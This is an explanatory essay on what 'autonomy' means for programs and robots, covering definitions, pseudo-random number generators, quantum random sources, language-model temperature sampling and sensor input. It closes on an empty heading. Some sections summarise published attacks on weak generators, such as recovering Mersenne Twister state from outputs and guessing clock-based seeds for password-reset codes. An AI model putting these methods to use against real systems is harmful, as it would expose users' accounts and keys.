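# What autonomy means in computing: random numbers, sensors, actuators and outcomes the programmer cannot predict

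## What it means to call a program autonomous

Autonomy, in computing and robotics, is the capacity of a program or machine to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Engineers apply the word to products such as robot vacuum cleaners, share-trading software and driverless cars. Standards bodies, roboticists and legislators define it differently, so a machine can meet one definition and fail another. In ordinary speech, autonomy means self-government by a being with purposes of its own. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) traces this sense to the Greek *nomos*, meaning law.

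### Programs, input and state

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. Its input is the data that reach it from outside, such as a keystroke, a file or a temperature reading. Its output is what it produces, such as text on a screen or a signal to a motor. Most programs also have an internal state, which consists of values in memory that depend on what has happened so far and affect what happens next.

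A thermostat shows why state matters. Suppose its program switches a heater on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when the room warms to 21 °C. At 20 °C the reading alone does not settle the output. If the heater is already running it keeps running, and if it is off it stays off. The program therefore has to store one fact, whether the heater is on, and its behaviour at each step is a function of two things:

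(next state, output) = *f*(current state, input)

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the starting state and all the input are the same. The thermostat is deterministic because if it starts in the "off" state and receives the readings 20, 19, 20, 21, 20, the heater will be off, on, on, off, off every time. The programmer still cannot say whether the heater will be running at noon next Tuesday, because that depends on readings that have not been taken yet.

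The programmer fixes the function *f* while writing the code, and the input arrives later, at run time (when the program is executing).

### Why "no human intervention" is too weak

The simplest definition of autonomy mentions only the absence of people. IEEE's page on robot standards, *Advancing Autonomous Robot Development and Adoption Through Standards*, has a version of it: "Autonomy is the ability to perform tasks without help." Almost any finished program meets this definition. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, *Minds and Machines*, 2017) illustrates this with a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. Nobody has to touch it as it prints from 2 to 541. Yet few people would call it autonomous, and the reason seems to be that the code settles every step in advance.

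They compare it with a program that trades shares. The program connects to a server, compares companies by criteria its designers have fully specified, and buys shares in the best one. Sometimes two companies tie for first place, and the designers have to provide for that. In one version, the program sends its user a message and buys whatever the user names in reply. In the other, the code breaks the tie by choosing the company that comes first in the alphabet, the oldest company or the newest, or by using a randomly generated number.

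The version that needs no reply looks more autonomous, and Johnson and Verdicchio agree that it is. But both versions differ from the prime printer, because the shares they buy depend on market data that arrive from the server at run time. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore call an artefact autonomous when its course of action is established at run time, without human intervention, on the basis of conditions in the environment where it operates. This operational autonomy increases as people need to intervene less and as the artefact can do more things.

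The robotics profession defines autonomy in much the same way. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". In a note to a draft of that vocabulary, ISO adds that one can judge the degree of autonomy in a given application by the quality of decision making and by independence, but it gives no scale for either.

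On this account, a program's output can be established when the code is written even if the programmer doesn't know what it will be. For example, a programmer can write a correct program that prints the prime numbers without knowing that the hundredth prime is 541. The code still determines that output, because no input could change it.

A deterministic program can have operational autonomy. The trading program that breaks ties alphabetically is as deterministic as the thermostat, since it will always buy the same shares when given the same market data. It has as much operational autonomy as the version that uses a random number, because in both versions the code and the data settle the purchase and no person does. Randomness only makes the choice harder to predict.

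Operational autonomy requires running without human intervention, so it depends partly on the arrangement in which a program runs and cannot always be determined from the code. In the code, the user's reply is one more piece of input. Suppose someone replaces the user with a second program that answers every query with the alphabetically first name. The trading program's code is unchanged, and it sends the same message and receives the same sort of reply, but the arrangement as a whole now runs without human intervention. A person intervenes by making a choice on the program's behalf. Market prices don't count as intervention, even though they come largely from human decisions, because those decisions are not made for the program.

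### Three kinds of artefact

Johnson and Verdicchio sort computational artefacts by how they connect to the world outside the computer. The simplest is a program alone, which takes in and puts out digital data. The trading program is of this kind. It may exchange data with other machines over a network and with people through a keyboard and a screen, but its operations remain digital.

The next kind of program has sensors, which are devices that turn a physical quantity, such as temperature or light, into digital input. Johnson and Verdicchio don't count a keyboard as a sensor, even though it converts finger movements into data. They argue that typing is just a person's way of entering characters that are already digital in kind, whereas a thermometer converts something that was never a symbol.

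The remaining group is programs with both sensors and actuators, which are usually called robots. An actuator is a device, such as a motor or a valve, that a program uses to change the physical world. One example of a robot is the Roomba, a wheeled vacuum cleaner that steers itself around a room. Other robots have arms, and some have weapons.

A garden sprinkler illustrates how sensors and actuators affect autonomy. A sprinkler on a timer waters at fixed intervals, so its owners have to switch it off after heavy rain and turn it on by hand in a drought. Adding a soil moisture sensor removes both chores. In a robot with wheels and arms, the same program can visit every garden in the neighbourhood, measure the soil moisture in each, and carry water or open a tap where the ground is dry. Each addition leaves people with less to do while the program runs, and the robot can also do much more than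 the sprinkler.

This sorting is rough. Johnson and Verdicchio offer the thermostat as their example of a program with sensors, but a thermostat also changes the physical world by switching a heater. They evidently use "actuators" to mean moving mechanical parts. Under the broader definition, the thermostat belongs with the robots. The ordering also doesn't reliably rank programs by autonomy. A trading program that handles thousands of companies a second without supervision has no body, yet it is not obviously less autonomous than a robot vacuum cleaner. The account provides no common measure for independence from people and breadth of action, so we can use it to compare two sprinklers but not a sprinkler and a trading program.

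### Automation and autonomy

Many engineers would call the thermostat and the sprinkler automated rather than autonomous. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Hager, Rus and colleagues, 2015), a white paper by four roboticists, states the contrast most clearly. It defines automation as carrying out a process by rules that the designers fix in advance, to reach a predetermined outcome under all the inputs they anticipate. The rules may be few, or they may differ for different products on an assembly line. An aircraft autopilot is automation in this sense. Engineers can usually test such a system against every input it will meet, or at least a representative set.

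An autonomous system receives a goal and a set of constraints. Hager and colleagues mention a car that drives to a destination while obeying traffic laws, a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches, and a bricklaying machine that follows plans to build a wall from whatever materials are on site. The designers could not write an explicit rule for every situation.

That last claim is puzzling if taken literally, because the car also runs a program, which gives the wheels some command for every combination of state and input it could receive. In that sense there is a rule for every situation. But no one has gone through the situations one by one and chosen a response to each. The engineers wrote a procedure for finding responses, and they can test it only on a sample of the roads the car will drive. The contrast therefore concerns how much the designers worked out beforehand, not whether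 the program is deterministic.

The computer scientist Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, makes a similar distinction but describes autonomous systems in more detail. He says an autonomous agent performs at least one of five functions for itself: perception, keeping a model of its surroundings up to date, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting its own behaviour. He compares a thermostat, an automatic shuttle train, a chess robot, a soccer robot and a driverless car. The thermostat's readings need no interpretation, and its designers can completely specify its controller, which has two modes. Sifakis therefore calls it automated but not autonomous. The chess robot has to extract the position of the pieces from a camera image, and nobody has computed its moves in advance, so it selects among strategies as the game proceeds. The soccer robot must do this under time pressure while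 the players move. The car faces a changing number of other vehicles under traffic rules that are hard to formalise.

The thermostat barely qualifies as autonomous under Johnson and Verdicchio's account, and it doesn't qualify under Sifakis's. They disagree mostly about what the word is for. Sifakis wants to explain why a driverless car is so much harder to build than a heating control, so a definition that covers both doesn't help him. The looser account is better for tracing where unpredictability comes from, because even a thermostat's maker cannot say when it will act.

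Some engineers in the car industry avoid the word "autonomous". SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, lists it as a deprecated term. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that even a highly independent vehicle relies on communication and cooperation with outside entities. An engineer quoted in Mobility Engineering objects instead that the word suggests the vehicle has something like self-governance, when it is an automated system.

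### A definition in force

Autonomy has also been part of a legal test since 2 February 2025. Apart from its separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the European Union's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system. The definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, begins with a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may also adapt after deployment, and it must infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

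Autonomy is explained only in the preamble. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. This requirement is easy to meet. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system that waits for a person to type in its input still qualifies if no one controls or exactly specifies the output by hand. Both trading programs therefore qualify, including the one that waits for its user's reply. The prime printer arguably qualifies too, although the Commission also links autonomy to interaction with an external environment, and it has hardly any.

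The requirement that an AI system "infer" excludes some autonomous programs from the Act. Recital 12 leaves out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the Commission's examples of such basic data processing include sorting a customer database and running an ordinary spreadsheet. The trading program operates autonomously, but it would probably fall outside the Act because its criteria and tie-break are hand-written. The guidelines also list a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores positions by hand-written rules among the systems that may fall outside the definition. Yet Sifakis's chess robot counts as autonomous partly because it works out its play during the game. So the features that make a machine autonomous to a roboticist don't necessarily make it an AI system under the Act.

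### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

The legal definition brings in training, a complication that the prime printer and the trading program do not have. Johnson and Verdicchio contrast run time with "compile time", their term for when a human designer writes the code. (Programmers normally use that term for the later step in which a tool translates the code into machine instructions.) Many current programs are trained after their code is written and before run time. The builders of a spam filter, one of the European Commission's examples, collect emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the filter's numerical parameters until its answers match the labels. These parameters are set before the filter receives a new message, but no person chose their values. The same is true of a language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly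 assigning probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word.

In the formula above, the people who build such a system write a procedure for finding *f*, and the *f* it finds depends largely on the data. *What is AI?*, the OECD's explanation of the international definition on which the EU modelled its own, observes that researchers see such a system's intelligence arise while they build it, while users see it when the system runs. Some systems keep learning after release, so the results of testing *f* on the day of release may not apply to the *f* in use a year later.

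Autonomy can also vary by how much of a program's design a person had to supply. *Continuum of Autonomy*, by Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, ranks programs on this basis. Programs that people design entirely by hand and that take no user input, such as the prime printer, are at one end. Next are programs that read a user's preferences, then programs that search for solutions, learn from labelled examples, or learn from occasional rewards. At the far end, people design only the laws of physics of a simulated world, or not even those. Humphrys notes that when people do less of the work, they may get something no one could have designed, but the result is harder to analyse and there is a greater risk that nothing interesting emerges. This scale measures independence from the designer, whereas operational autonomy is largely independence from the user, and a program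 can have much of one and little of the other. A spam filter that learned its parameters from data but only flags messages for a person to delete is more independent of its designer than of its user. The reverse is true of a hand-coded trading program running unattended.

### Four reasons for using the word

When an engineer calls a machine autonomous, the claim may rest on any of four facts. The machine may generate some of the data it acts on, as the trading program does when it breaks a tie with a random number. It may act on input that nobody specified in advance, as the sprinkler does with its soil readings. It may act physically, through motors and valves, in ways that affect other people. Or it may do something its makers did not foresee.

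These four often occur together in a robot, which is perhaps why one word came to cover them all, but none of them guarantees the others. A program can print random numbers without a sensor or actuator, and a factory arm can swing half a tonne of steel along a path that its programmer fixed to the millimetre. The last of the four, unpredictability, differs in kind because it concerns what somebody knows as well as what the machine does. As Johnson and Verdicchio point out, anyone who applied the trading program's criteria to the same market data could name the company it would choose before it bought a share.

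## Random numbers: data a program generates for itself

When the trading program breaks a tie with a random number, it acts on data that neither its user nor the stock market supplied. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose output looks random to anyone who does not know its state. The procedure computes its whole sequence from one starting value, the seed. How predictable the purchase is therefore depends on who can find out the seed or the state.

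### A generator with sixteen states

A generator can be small enough to run by hand. This one multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16:

*x*′ = (5*x* + 3) mod 16

Suppose the seed is 7. Five times 7 plus 3 is 38, and dividing 38 by 16 leaves 6, so the first output is 6. Putting 6 through the same rule gives 33, which leaves 1, and 1 gives 8. The full sequence is

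6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7

After sixteen steps the generator is back at 7 and the sequence starts again.

The trading program needs only two outcomes to break a tie, so it splits the sixteen possible values evenly, buying company A on 0 to 7 and company B on 8 to 15. With seed 7 it draws 6 and buys A, and with seed 8 it draws 11 and buys B. The code and the market data are the same in both runs, and only the seed differs.

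In the previous section's formula, a generator is a program whose next state depends only on its current state, with no input after the seed. Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues (2006) show in *Pseudorandom Number Generation* that a generator must therefore eventually repeat itself, because a computer's memory has a finite number of states. Once the generator returns to an earlier state, it goes through the same sequence again. A generator with sixteen possible states must return to an earlier one within sixteen steps.

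The sequence above is also flawed because its numbers alternate between even and odd. Multiplying an odd number by 5 gives an odd number, and adding 3 makes it even. The same steps turn an even number odd, and subtracting multiples of 16 doesn't change whether a number is even or odd. If the programmer had assigned the even numbers to A and the odd ones to B, ties would have gone to A and B alternately for as long as the program ran.

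Generators of this type, called linear congruential generators, were the standard for decades. Matsumoto and colleagues find the same alternation in an example generator from a 1980s document on the programming language C. It multiplies by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹. The larger numbers don't prevent the alternation, because the divisor is still a power of two.

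Neighbouring seeds also cause problems, because they can give related outputs. In the sixteen-state generator, any two neighbouring seeds give first outputs that are 5 apart, counting 0 as the number after 15. Seeds 7 and 8, for example, give 6 and 11. Better generators can have a subtler form of this fault. Matsumoto and colleagues report that in 45 of the 58 generators in the GNU Scientific Library, a free collection of mathematical software, seeds that followed a regular pattern, such as 0, 100, 200, could produce strongly correlated sequences.

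### Reading the state from the output

The output of the sixteen-state generator is its state, so anyone who knows the rule and sees one output can compute all the rest. For example, 10 always follows 11. Each purchase shows only whether the number was below 8, but five consecutive ties are always enough to identify the state. The purchases A, B, B, B could have come from the numbers 1, 8, 11, 10 or from 5, 12, 15, 14. The fifth purchase distinguishes the two sequences, because the next number is 5 (company A) in the first and 9 (company B) in the second.

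Generators in practical use have far more states. One of the most widely used is the Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed in 1996 and 1997. It works on 624 words of 32 bits each, and according to Hiroshima University's *What is Mersenne Twister (MT)?*, its sequence repeats only after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps, a number with 6,002 digits. To make a new word, the generator joins the top bit of the oldest word to the lower 31 bits of the next one, shifts the result by one place, and combines it with a third word from further along. It scrambles the new word before outputting it.

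That last scrambling step is reversible. *I Forgot Your Password* (Argyros and Kiayias) explains that someone who records 624 consecutive outputs can undo the scrambling on each of them to recover the complete state, and then compute every later output. A good seed doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to guess anything.

Programmers have argued about how much this matters. In *Should our default random number generator be secure?*, van Rossum (2015) relays a complaint about Python, the programming language he created. Python's default generator, a Mersenne Twister, took a 2,500-byte seed from the operating system, which is far too long to guess. Theo de Raadt, the founder of the operating system OpenBSD, agreed that the seed was fine but objected that people were using the generator for security without realising how unsafe that was. Van Rossum replied that it wasn't meant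 for security and that Python had other functions for that. Matsumoto, one of the Twister's makers, also warns in *Mersenne Twister Home Page* that it is basically for simulations and isn't cryptographically secure as it stands.

Many programs release only part of each number, as the trading program does when it turns a number into a purchase. This slows an attack but does not stop it. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (2019) describes the generator's rule as linear, meaning each bit of the new state is a sum of certain bits of the old state (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Each bit an observer sees therefore gives one equation about the starting state. Argyros and Kiayias built a program that collects and solves these equations. The starting state has 19,937 unknown bits and a purchase reveals one bit, so an observer of the trading program would need to see at least 19,937 ties.

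Cryptographic generators have to meet a stricter requirement. Under the definition that Matsumoto and colleagues give, the generator must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that the work does not grow too quickly as the seed gets longer. It must also be impossible for any polynomial-time procedure to guess the next output. No polynomial-time test can distinguish the output of such a generator from a genuinely random sequence.

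Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published one such generator in 1986. It squares the current number, divides the result by a fixed number *N*, keeps the remainder, and outputs only the remainder's last bit. *N* is the product of two prime numbers. With *N* = 11 × 23 = 253 and seed 3, the states are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31 and 202, and the output bits are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. In practice *N* has hundreds of digits. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that an efficient way to guess the next bit would also give an efficient way to find the prime factors of large numbers, which mathematicians have sought for decades without success. The proof of security therefore depends on the widely accepted assumption that finding these factors is hard. The generator is also much slower than the Twister, so people who run large simulations rarely use it.

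A cryptographic generator is just as deterministic as the sixteen-state one. *Improvement of explanation of Mersenne Twister in 9.6 random section* (2017), a suggestion to the editors of Python's manual, points out that even the provably secure generators are deterministic functions of their seeds, so determinism cannot disqualify the Twister from cryptography. The Twister is unsuitable because someone who has watched its output for long enough can predict what comes next.

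### Guessing the seed

The designer of a generator knows its rule but usually not the seed of a particular run. Johnson and Verdicchio describe a generator that takes its seed from the computer's clock, using the millisecond at which the program started. Even the designer can't predict its output without knowing that time. They say the exact time is extremely difficult to find out, so the trading program's choice will probably look random.

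How difficult it is to find the seed depends on how far someone can narrow down the time. A clock that counts milliseconds gives 60,000 possible seeds a minute. Suppose a rival knows the rule and the minute in which the trading program started. An ordinary computer can run the generator from all 60,000 seeds in a moment and discard those that don't reproduce the purchases seen so far. If different seeds give unrelated sequences, each tie eliminates about half of the wrong seeds. After 16 ties about one wrong seed is left, and after 26 the chance that any remains is less than one in a thousand.

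With so few seeds, separate copies of the program may also behave identically. If 300 copies start at random moments within the same minute, the chance that at least two start in the same millisecond is about 53 per cent. Those copies will break every tie in the same way if the same ties arise.

In 1995 Goldberg and Wagner, two doctoral students at Berkeley, showed that a clock-based seed could undermine the security of the web. Netscape's browser encrypted messages, such as a customer's credit card number, with a secret key from a pseudo-random generator. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* describes how they took the finished program apart, because the company would not release details, and found that the seed depended on only three quantities: the time of day, the identification number the operating system had given the browser's process, and the number of the process that had launched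 it. The browser put these through MD5, a standard scrambling function that anyone can run.

An attacker with an account on the same Unix machine could look up both process numbers with an ordinary command. The attacker could also learn the time to within a second using software that records network traffic. Only the microseconds remained unknown, which left a million possible seeds. The attacker could check each guess because the browser drew two numbers in a row, sent the first over the network unencrypted, and used the second as its key. A seed that reproduced the first number also gave the key. Goldberg and Wagner needed about 25 seconds to test all million seeds on a workstation of the time.

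An attacker elsewhere on the network did not know the process numbers, but the key still held at most 47 bits of randomness. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 47 bits allow about 140 trillion, whereas the 128-bit keys in the American version of the browser should have allowed more than 10³⁸. The attacker could narrow the search further because the launching process often had the number 1, and an email to a non-existent user on the machine could bounce back with a recent process number in its header. Goldberg and Wagner estimated that a remote attacker could break the encryption in minutes.

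Johnson and Verdicchio's phrase "extremely difficult" therefore applies to a user who isn't trying to find the seed. The browser's designers could not have said which key it would use next, but that did not mean that a determined stranger couldn't find out.

Programmers kept using clocks after this. Argyros and Kiayias studied websites written in the language PHP, some of which created password-reset codes from a clock that counts microseconds. A website's replies include the time to the second, which leaves a million possible clock readings. To narrow these down, an attacker can request a reset for their own account and, immediately afterwards, one for the victim's. The attacker can work out one clock reading from their own code, and the victim's code comes from a slightly later reading. On one of the servers that Argyros and Kiayias tested, the two readings were on average only 47 microseconds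 apart.

Netscape's remedy was a better seed. ElGamal (1995), the company's chief scientist, set out the plan in *Random seed* and asked outside experts for comments. The browser would feed many facts about the computer into MD5, in the hope that an attacker could not guess all of them. These included the mouse position, the last key pressed, the running processes, the free disk space and part of the screen's contents. The browser would also read the fastest available clock at each of the first 100 to 500 system events. A year later, another Netscape engineer, Karlton (1996), confirmed in *Mousepad RNG's?* that the fault had been in the seed and said that the browser now renewed it reasonably often while running.

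Almost everything on ElGamal's list comes from outside the generator, and some of it comes from the movements of a person's hand. The browser computed its random numbers, but the information it had collected made them hard to guess.

### Numbers from physical events

Operating systems now do this collecting for all the programs on a computer. They gather small irregularities, such as the exact timing of keystrokes and disk activity, into a store called an entropy pool, and use it to seed a cryptographic generator. The generator then produces a long pseudo-random sequence from this physical seed. Heimes (2012), in *Misleading warning in random module docs*, advised that Python programmers who need secure random numbers should generally get them from this source, called /dev/urandom on Linux.

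Other devices take every bit from a physical event. *A Fast and Compact Quantum Random Number Generator* (Jennewein, Achleitner and colleagues, 2008) describes one built around a beam splitter, a half-silvered mirror that lets a photon (a particle of light) through or reflects it with equal probability. A red light-emitting diode supplies the photons, and each of the two paths has a detector. A photon at one detector sets an electronic switch to 0, and a photon at the other sets it to 1. The switch changes up to about 35 million times a second, but a computer reads it only a million times a second, so each reading is practically independent of the one before. The physicists needed the device for an experiment on quantum entanglement, which could not use a pseudo-random generator because such generators are deterministic.

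Johnson and Verdicchio connect a device of this kind to the trading program, which buys from the first company if the device produces a 0 and from the second if it produces a 1. Nobody can then predict the purchase, even with the complete code and the exact starting time.

Physical bits are not always more evenly distributed than computed ones. Jennewein and colleagues found slight irregularities in samples of 80 million bits, and attributed them to imperfect adjustment and perhaps to reading the switch too often. *Optical Quantum Random Number Generator* describes a similar device that leads both paths to a single detector, because two detectors may respond slightly differently. According to Matsumoto and colleagues, most commercial devices combine the physical source with a pseudo-random generator to remove such imbalances.

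Matsumoto and colleagues' more basic objection to physical random numbers is that nobody can reproduce them. To repeat a simulation that used them, a scientist must have stored every number, whereas with a pseudo-random generator the seed is enough. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, warns that two generators with the same seed produce identical numbers, so anyone who guesses the seed can predict the entire sequence. The same predictability helps engineers find faults. If the trading program's log contains the seed, they can rerun the program with the same market data and watch it break each tie as it did before.

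Many of the physical sources that engineers often call "true" random generators are random only in the sense that nobody can keep track of the details. Jennewein and colleagues point out that electronic noise and microphone signals come from large systems that, in classical physics, evolve deterministically in principle. *Classical, Quantum and Biological Randomness as Relative Unpredictability* (Calude and Longo, 2016) proposes defining randomness as "unpredictability with respect to the intended theory and measurement". A classical event such as the fall of a die has a cause, but it may be a difference too small for any instrument to detect. In standard quantum theory, by contrast, nothing about the photon beforehand determines which path it will be found in.

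Calude and Longo note that this indeterminism became a postulate of quantum theory and that some physicists still reject it. It has some mathematical support from the Kochen–Specker theorem, which states that the results of all possible measurements on a quantum system cannot all be fixed beforehand if each result must be the same whichever compatible measurements accompany it. The version they use applies only to systems with at least three distinguishable states, so it doesn't cover the simplest beam splitter, where a photon can leave a mirror in only two ways. Nobody has a way to predict that beam splitter's output in practice, but the claim that it is unpredictable in principle depends on the standard interpretation of quantum theory.

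### How much information a sequence holds

A good pseudo-random sequence and a physical one can pass the same statistical tests but contain very different amounts of information. One way to measure this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence and then stops. A sequence of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A finite sequence is random if it has no description shorter than itself, according to a definition that Matsumoto and colleagues attribute to Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

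Pseudo-random output fails this test as soon as it is reasonably long. Suppose the code for a Mersenne Twister takes up 2,000 bytes, or 16,000 bits, and somebody runs it from a 32-bit seed to print a million bits. A complete description of the output consists of the code, the seed, and the number of bits to print, which takes another 20 bits to write down:

complexity ≤ 16,000 + 32 + 20 = 16,052 bits

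This is less than 2 per cent of the length of the sequence. Printing ten million bits would add only four bits to the description, because only the last number gets longer. The code is the same in every run, so only the seed distinguishes one million-bit sequence from another. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences.

Nearly all of those possible sequences have no short description, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are fewer than 2^999,981 programs of 999,980 bits or less, and each prints at most one sequence. So fewer than one in 500,000 of the million-bit sequences has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself. An ideal beam splitter produces every million-bit sequence with equal probability, so almost certainly nobody can compress its output to any useful extent.

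A beam splitter used to generate random bits could in principle produce a million zeros. Calude and Longo therefore distinguish the randomness of a process from the randomness of its outcome. Testing the outcome can't fully establish whether the process was random, and Jennewein and colleagues concede that no finite sample could prove their device random beyond doubt.

The output of a secure generator isn't random in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short description of it exists, namely the code and the seed. It is random by the cryptographers' definition, which depends on whether anyone could exploit that description. Someone without the seed has no feasible way to find it, so for them the output is as hard to predict as the photons.

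A program generates its own data only in a limited sense. A generator produces a long sequence from a seed, but to someone who knows the generator's rule, the sequence contains no more uncertainty than the seed did.

### How a language model draws its next token

Language models usually use a random number to choose each token. The neural network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, which requires no random number. A separate, much simpler step then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random.

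That step has a setting called the temperature, *T*, which determines how strongly the higher scores dominate. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the text is "The cat slept on the" and, to keep the example small, only three tokens are possible.

| Token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
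|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| bed | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| roof | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the probabilities. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential step, so the gaps between the scores widen.

To make the draw, the program lays the probabilities end to end and gets a number between 0 and 1 from a generator. At temperature 1, "sofa" covers numbers below 0.665, "bed" covers those from there to 0.910, and "roof" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 gives "bed". At temperature 0.5, "sofa" covers everything up to 0.867, so the same number gives "sofa". The network, the text and the random number stay the same, and the word changes because somebody chose a different temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring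 token takes up the whole range and the draw no longer matters, although real services can still vary their answers for other reasons.

Small differences accumulate, because each token becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next scores. If two runs draw independently and face the scores 2, 1 and 0 at every step, then at temperature 1 they pick the same token with a probability of 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51. The chance that they agree on ten tokens in a row is about one in 800, compared with about one in 15 at temperature 0.5. In a real model the scores change from step to step, but independent draws are still the main reason a chatbot often gives two different answers to the same question. An operator who fixes the seed can make the draws repeat, and if the scores are also the same, the text will be too.

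A surprising word may appear because the draw landed on a token with a low probability, as it does about one time in eleven for "roof" at temperature 1. It may also appear because the network gave a high probability to a word that its makers did not expect. In that case the random number contributes little, and the training and the text explain the word.

### What the random number decides

A random tie-break takes a decision away from the user, and the designer cannot predict which company the program will buy. But the designer still sets the odds and limits the draw to companies that came first by criteria the designer chose. Giving company A the values 0 to 11 instead of 0 to 7 would raise its chance of winning a tie from a half to three quarters.

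The designer can also predict the results in aggregate. With even odds and a sound generator, company A will win between 469 and 531 of a thousand ties about 95 per cent of the time. The designer can therefore predict quite accurately how the program will divide its purchases over a year, even without being able to predict any single one. Similarly, a language model's operator doesn't know which word will come next but can see the probability of each candidate.

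Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the unpredictability of the individual purchase to what people don't know or can't know. With a pseudo-random generator, people lack the rule or the starting time, while with a beam splitter they lack information that nobody could have obtained. The program doesn't judge which company is better in either case. Its criteria have already ranked the two as equal, and whether the generator returns 6 or 11 doesn't depend on their merits.

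In this sense, a program is autonomous when it makes a choice independently of the user, using either a rule and a seed or physical chance. A trading firm might prefer a random tie-break to an alphabetical one because a random choice favours neither company in the long run and rivals cannot anticipate the purchase unless they work out the seed.

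## Sensors and other input the programmer did not specify

A pseudo-random generator only produces the sequence its seed determines, whereas a sensor can supply new information every time a program reads it. The programmer decides what the sensor measures and how the program responds to each reading, but the readings depend on the weather, the soil or whatever else surrounds the sensor while the program runs.

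### From wet soil to a number

Suppose a garden sprinkler has a moisture probe whose voltage rises steadily with the wetness of the soil, from 0 volts in completely dry soil to just under 5 volts in soaked soil. The voltage varies continuously, but the program needs a reading with a limited number of digits, taken at a definite moment. A component called an analogue-to-digital converter produces this reading by capturing the voltage at one instant, which engineers call sampling, and then rounding it to one of a fixed set of levels.

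A 10-bit converter has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 levels, numbered from 0 to 1,023. Each level covers about 4.9 thousandths of a volt, and the reading is

reading = 1,024 × voltage / 5, rounded down

A reading of 2.37 volts gives 485.4, so the program receives 485. The program then applies a test that its programmer wrote in advance. It opens the valve if the number is below 400 and otherwise keeps it shut.

Both steps lose information. A voltage of 1.9530 gives a reading of 399 and 1.9532 gives 400, so a difference of 0.0002 volts can determine whether the garden gets water. A gardener whose meter shows two decimal places would see 1.95 in both cases and could not tell whether the garden would be watered.

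Sampling misses whatever happens between readings. A program that reads a soil moisture probe once a minute misses very little, because soil dries over hours. If the same program read a light sensor next to a lamp that flashes for one second at the start of every minute, the readings would show either constant light or constant darkness, depending on when it took the first one.

The designer also decides what kinds of events can affect the program. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that choosing a temperature sensor rather than a light sensor determines which features of the surroundings will influence a device. The sprinkler with a moisture probe will not respond to a heatwave until the soil starts to dry out.

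### Two ways to water a garden

Johnson and Verdicchio's two garden-watering devices, one with a timer and one with a moisture sensor, differ in what a person must know to predict when they will water. If the timer opens the valve at six every morning for ten minutes, anyone who has read the code and knows the clock is right can write out next year's schedule. Nobody can do this for the device with the sensor, because nobody knows how much rain will fall.

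To predict the second device, someone has to keep observing its surroundings while it runs, but its owners bought it so they would no longer have to watch the weather. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that autonomy and unpredictability become linked because people pay less attention to a device that needs no help, so they don't know what input it has received. A neighbour who put a similar probe in the same flower bed could predict the valve fairly well.

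The sensor makes the state of the garden easier to predict, even though the device's maker cannot say when the valve will next open. A timer may leave the soil parched or waterlogged depending on the month, but with a working probe and enough water, the soil should rarely be much drier than the threshold. An owner who cares about the plants may therefore find the device with the sensor more predictable.

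### A response to every reading

A programmer can provide for input that nobody has seen by writing a rule that covers every possible value. The sprinkler's program does this with a one-line test, which opens the valve for readings from 0 to 399 and keeps it shut for the other 624 of the 1,024 possible readings.

The possible sequences of readings are another matter. A probe read once a minute produces 1,440 readings a day, and each reading has 10 bits. The number of possible histories for one day is therefore

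1,024¹⁴⁴⁰ = 2¹⁴⁴⁰⁰

which is a number with 4,335 digits. Most of these histories could never occur in real soil, which does not go from soaked to bone dry in a minute and back again in the next. But suppose that each reading can differ from the previous one by at most one level. There are then three possibilities at almost every step, and the number of histories still has about 690 digits. The programmer has specified what the sprinkler will do in every one of them without being able to list them.

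Engineers can test this program completely with 1,024 tests, because its response depends only on the current reading. If the program instead acted on its last ten readings, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. The engineers would have to test a sample or reason about the code. Reasoning works well if the program averages the ten readings, since the average is below 400 exactly when the sum is below 4,000. It works much less well for a neural network, whose parameters do not sort its input into groups that a person can easily describe.

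### Machines that wait for the world

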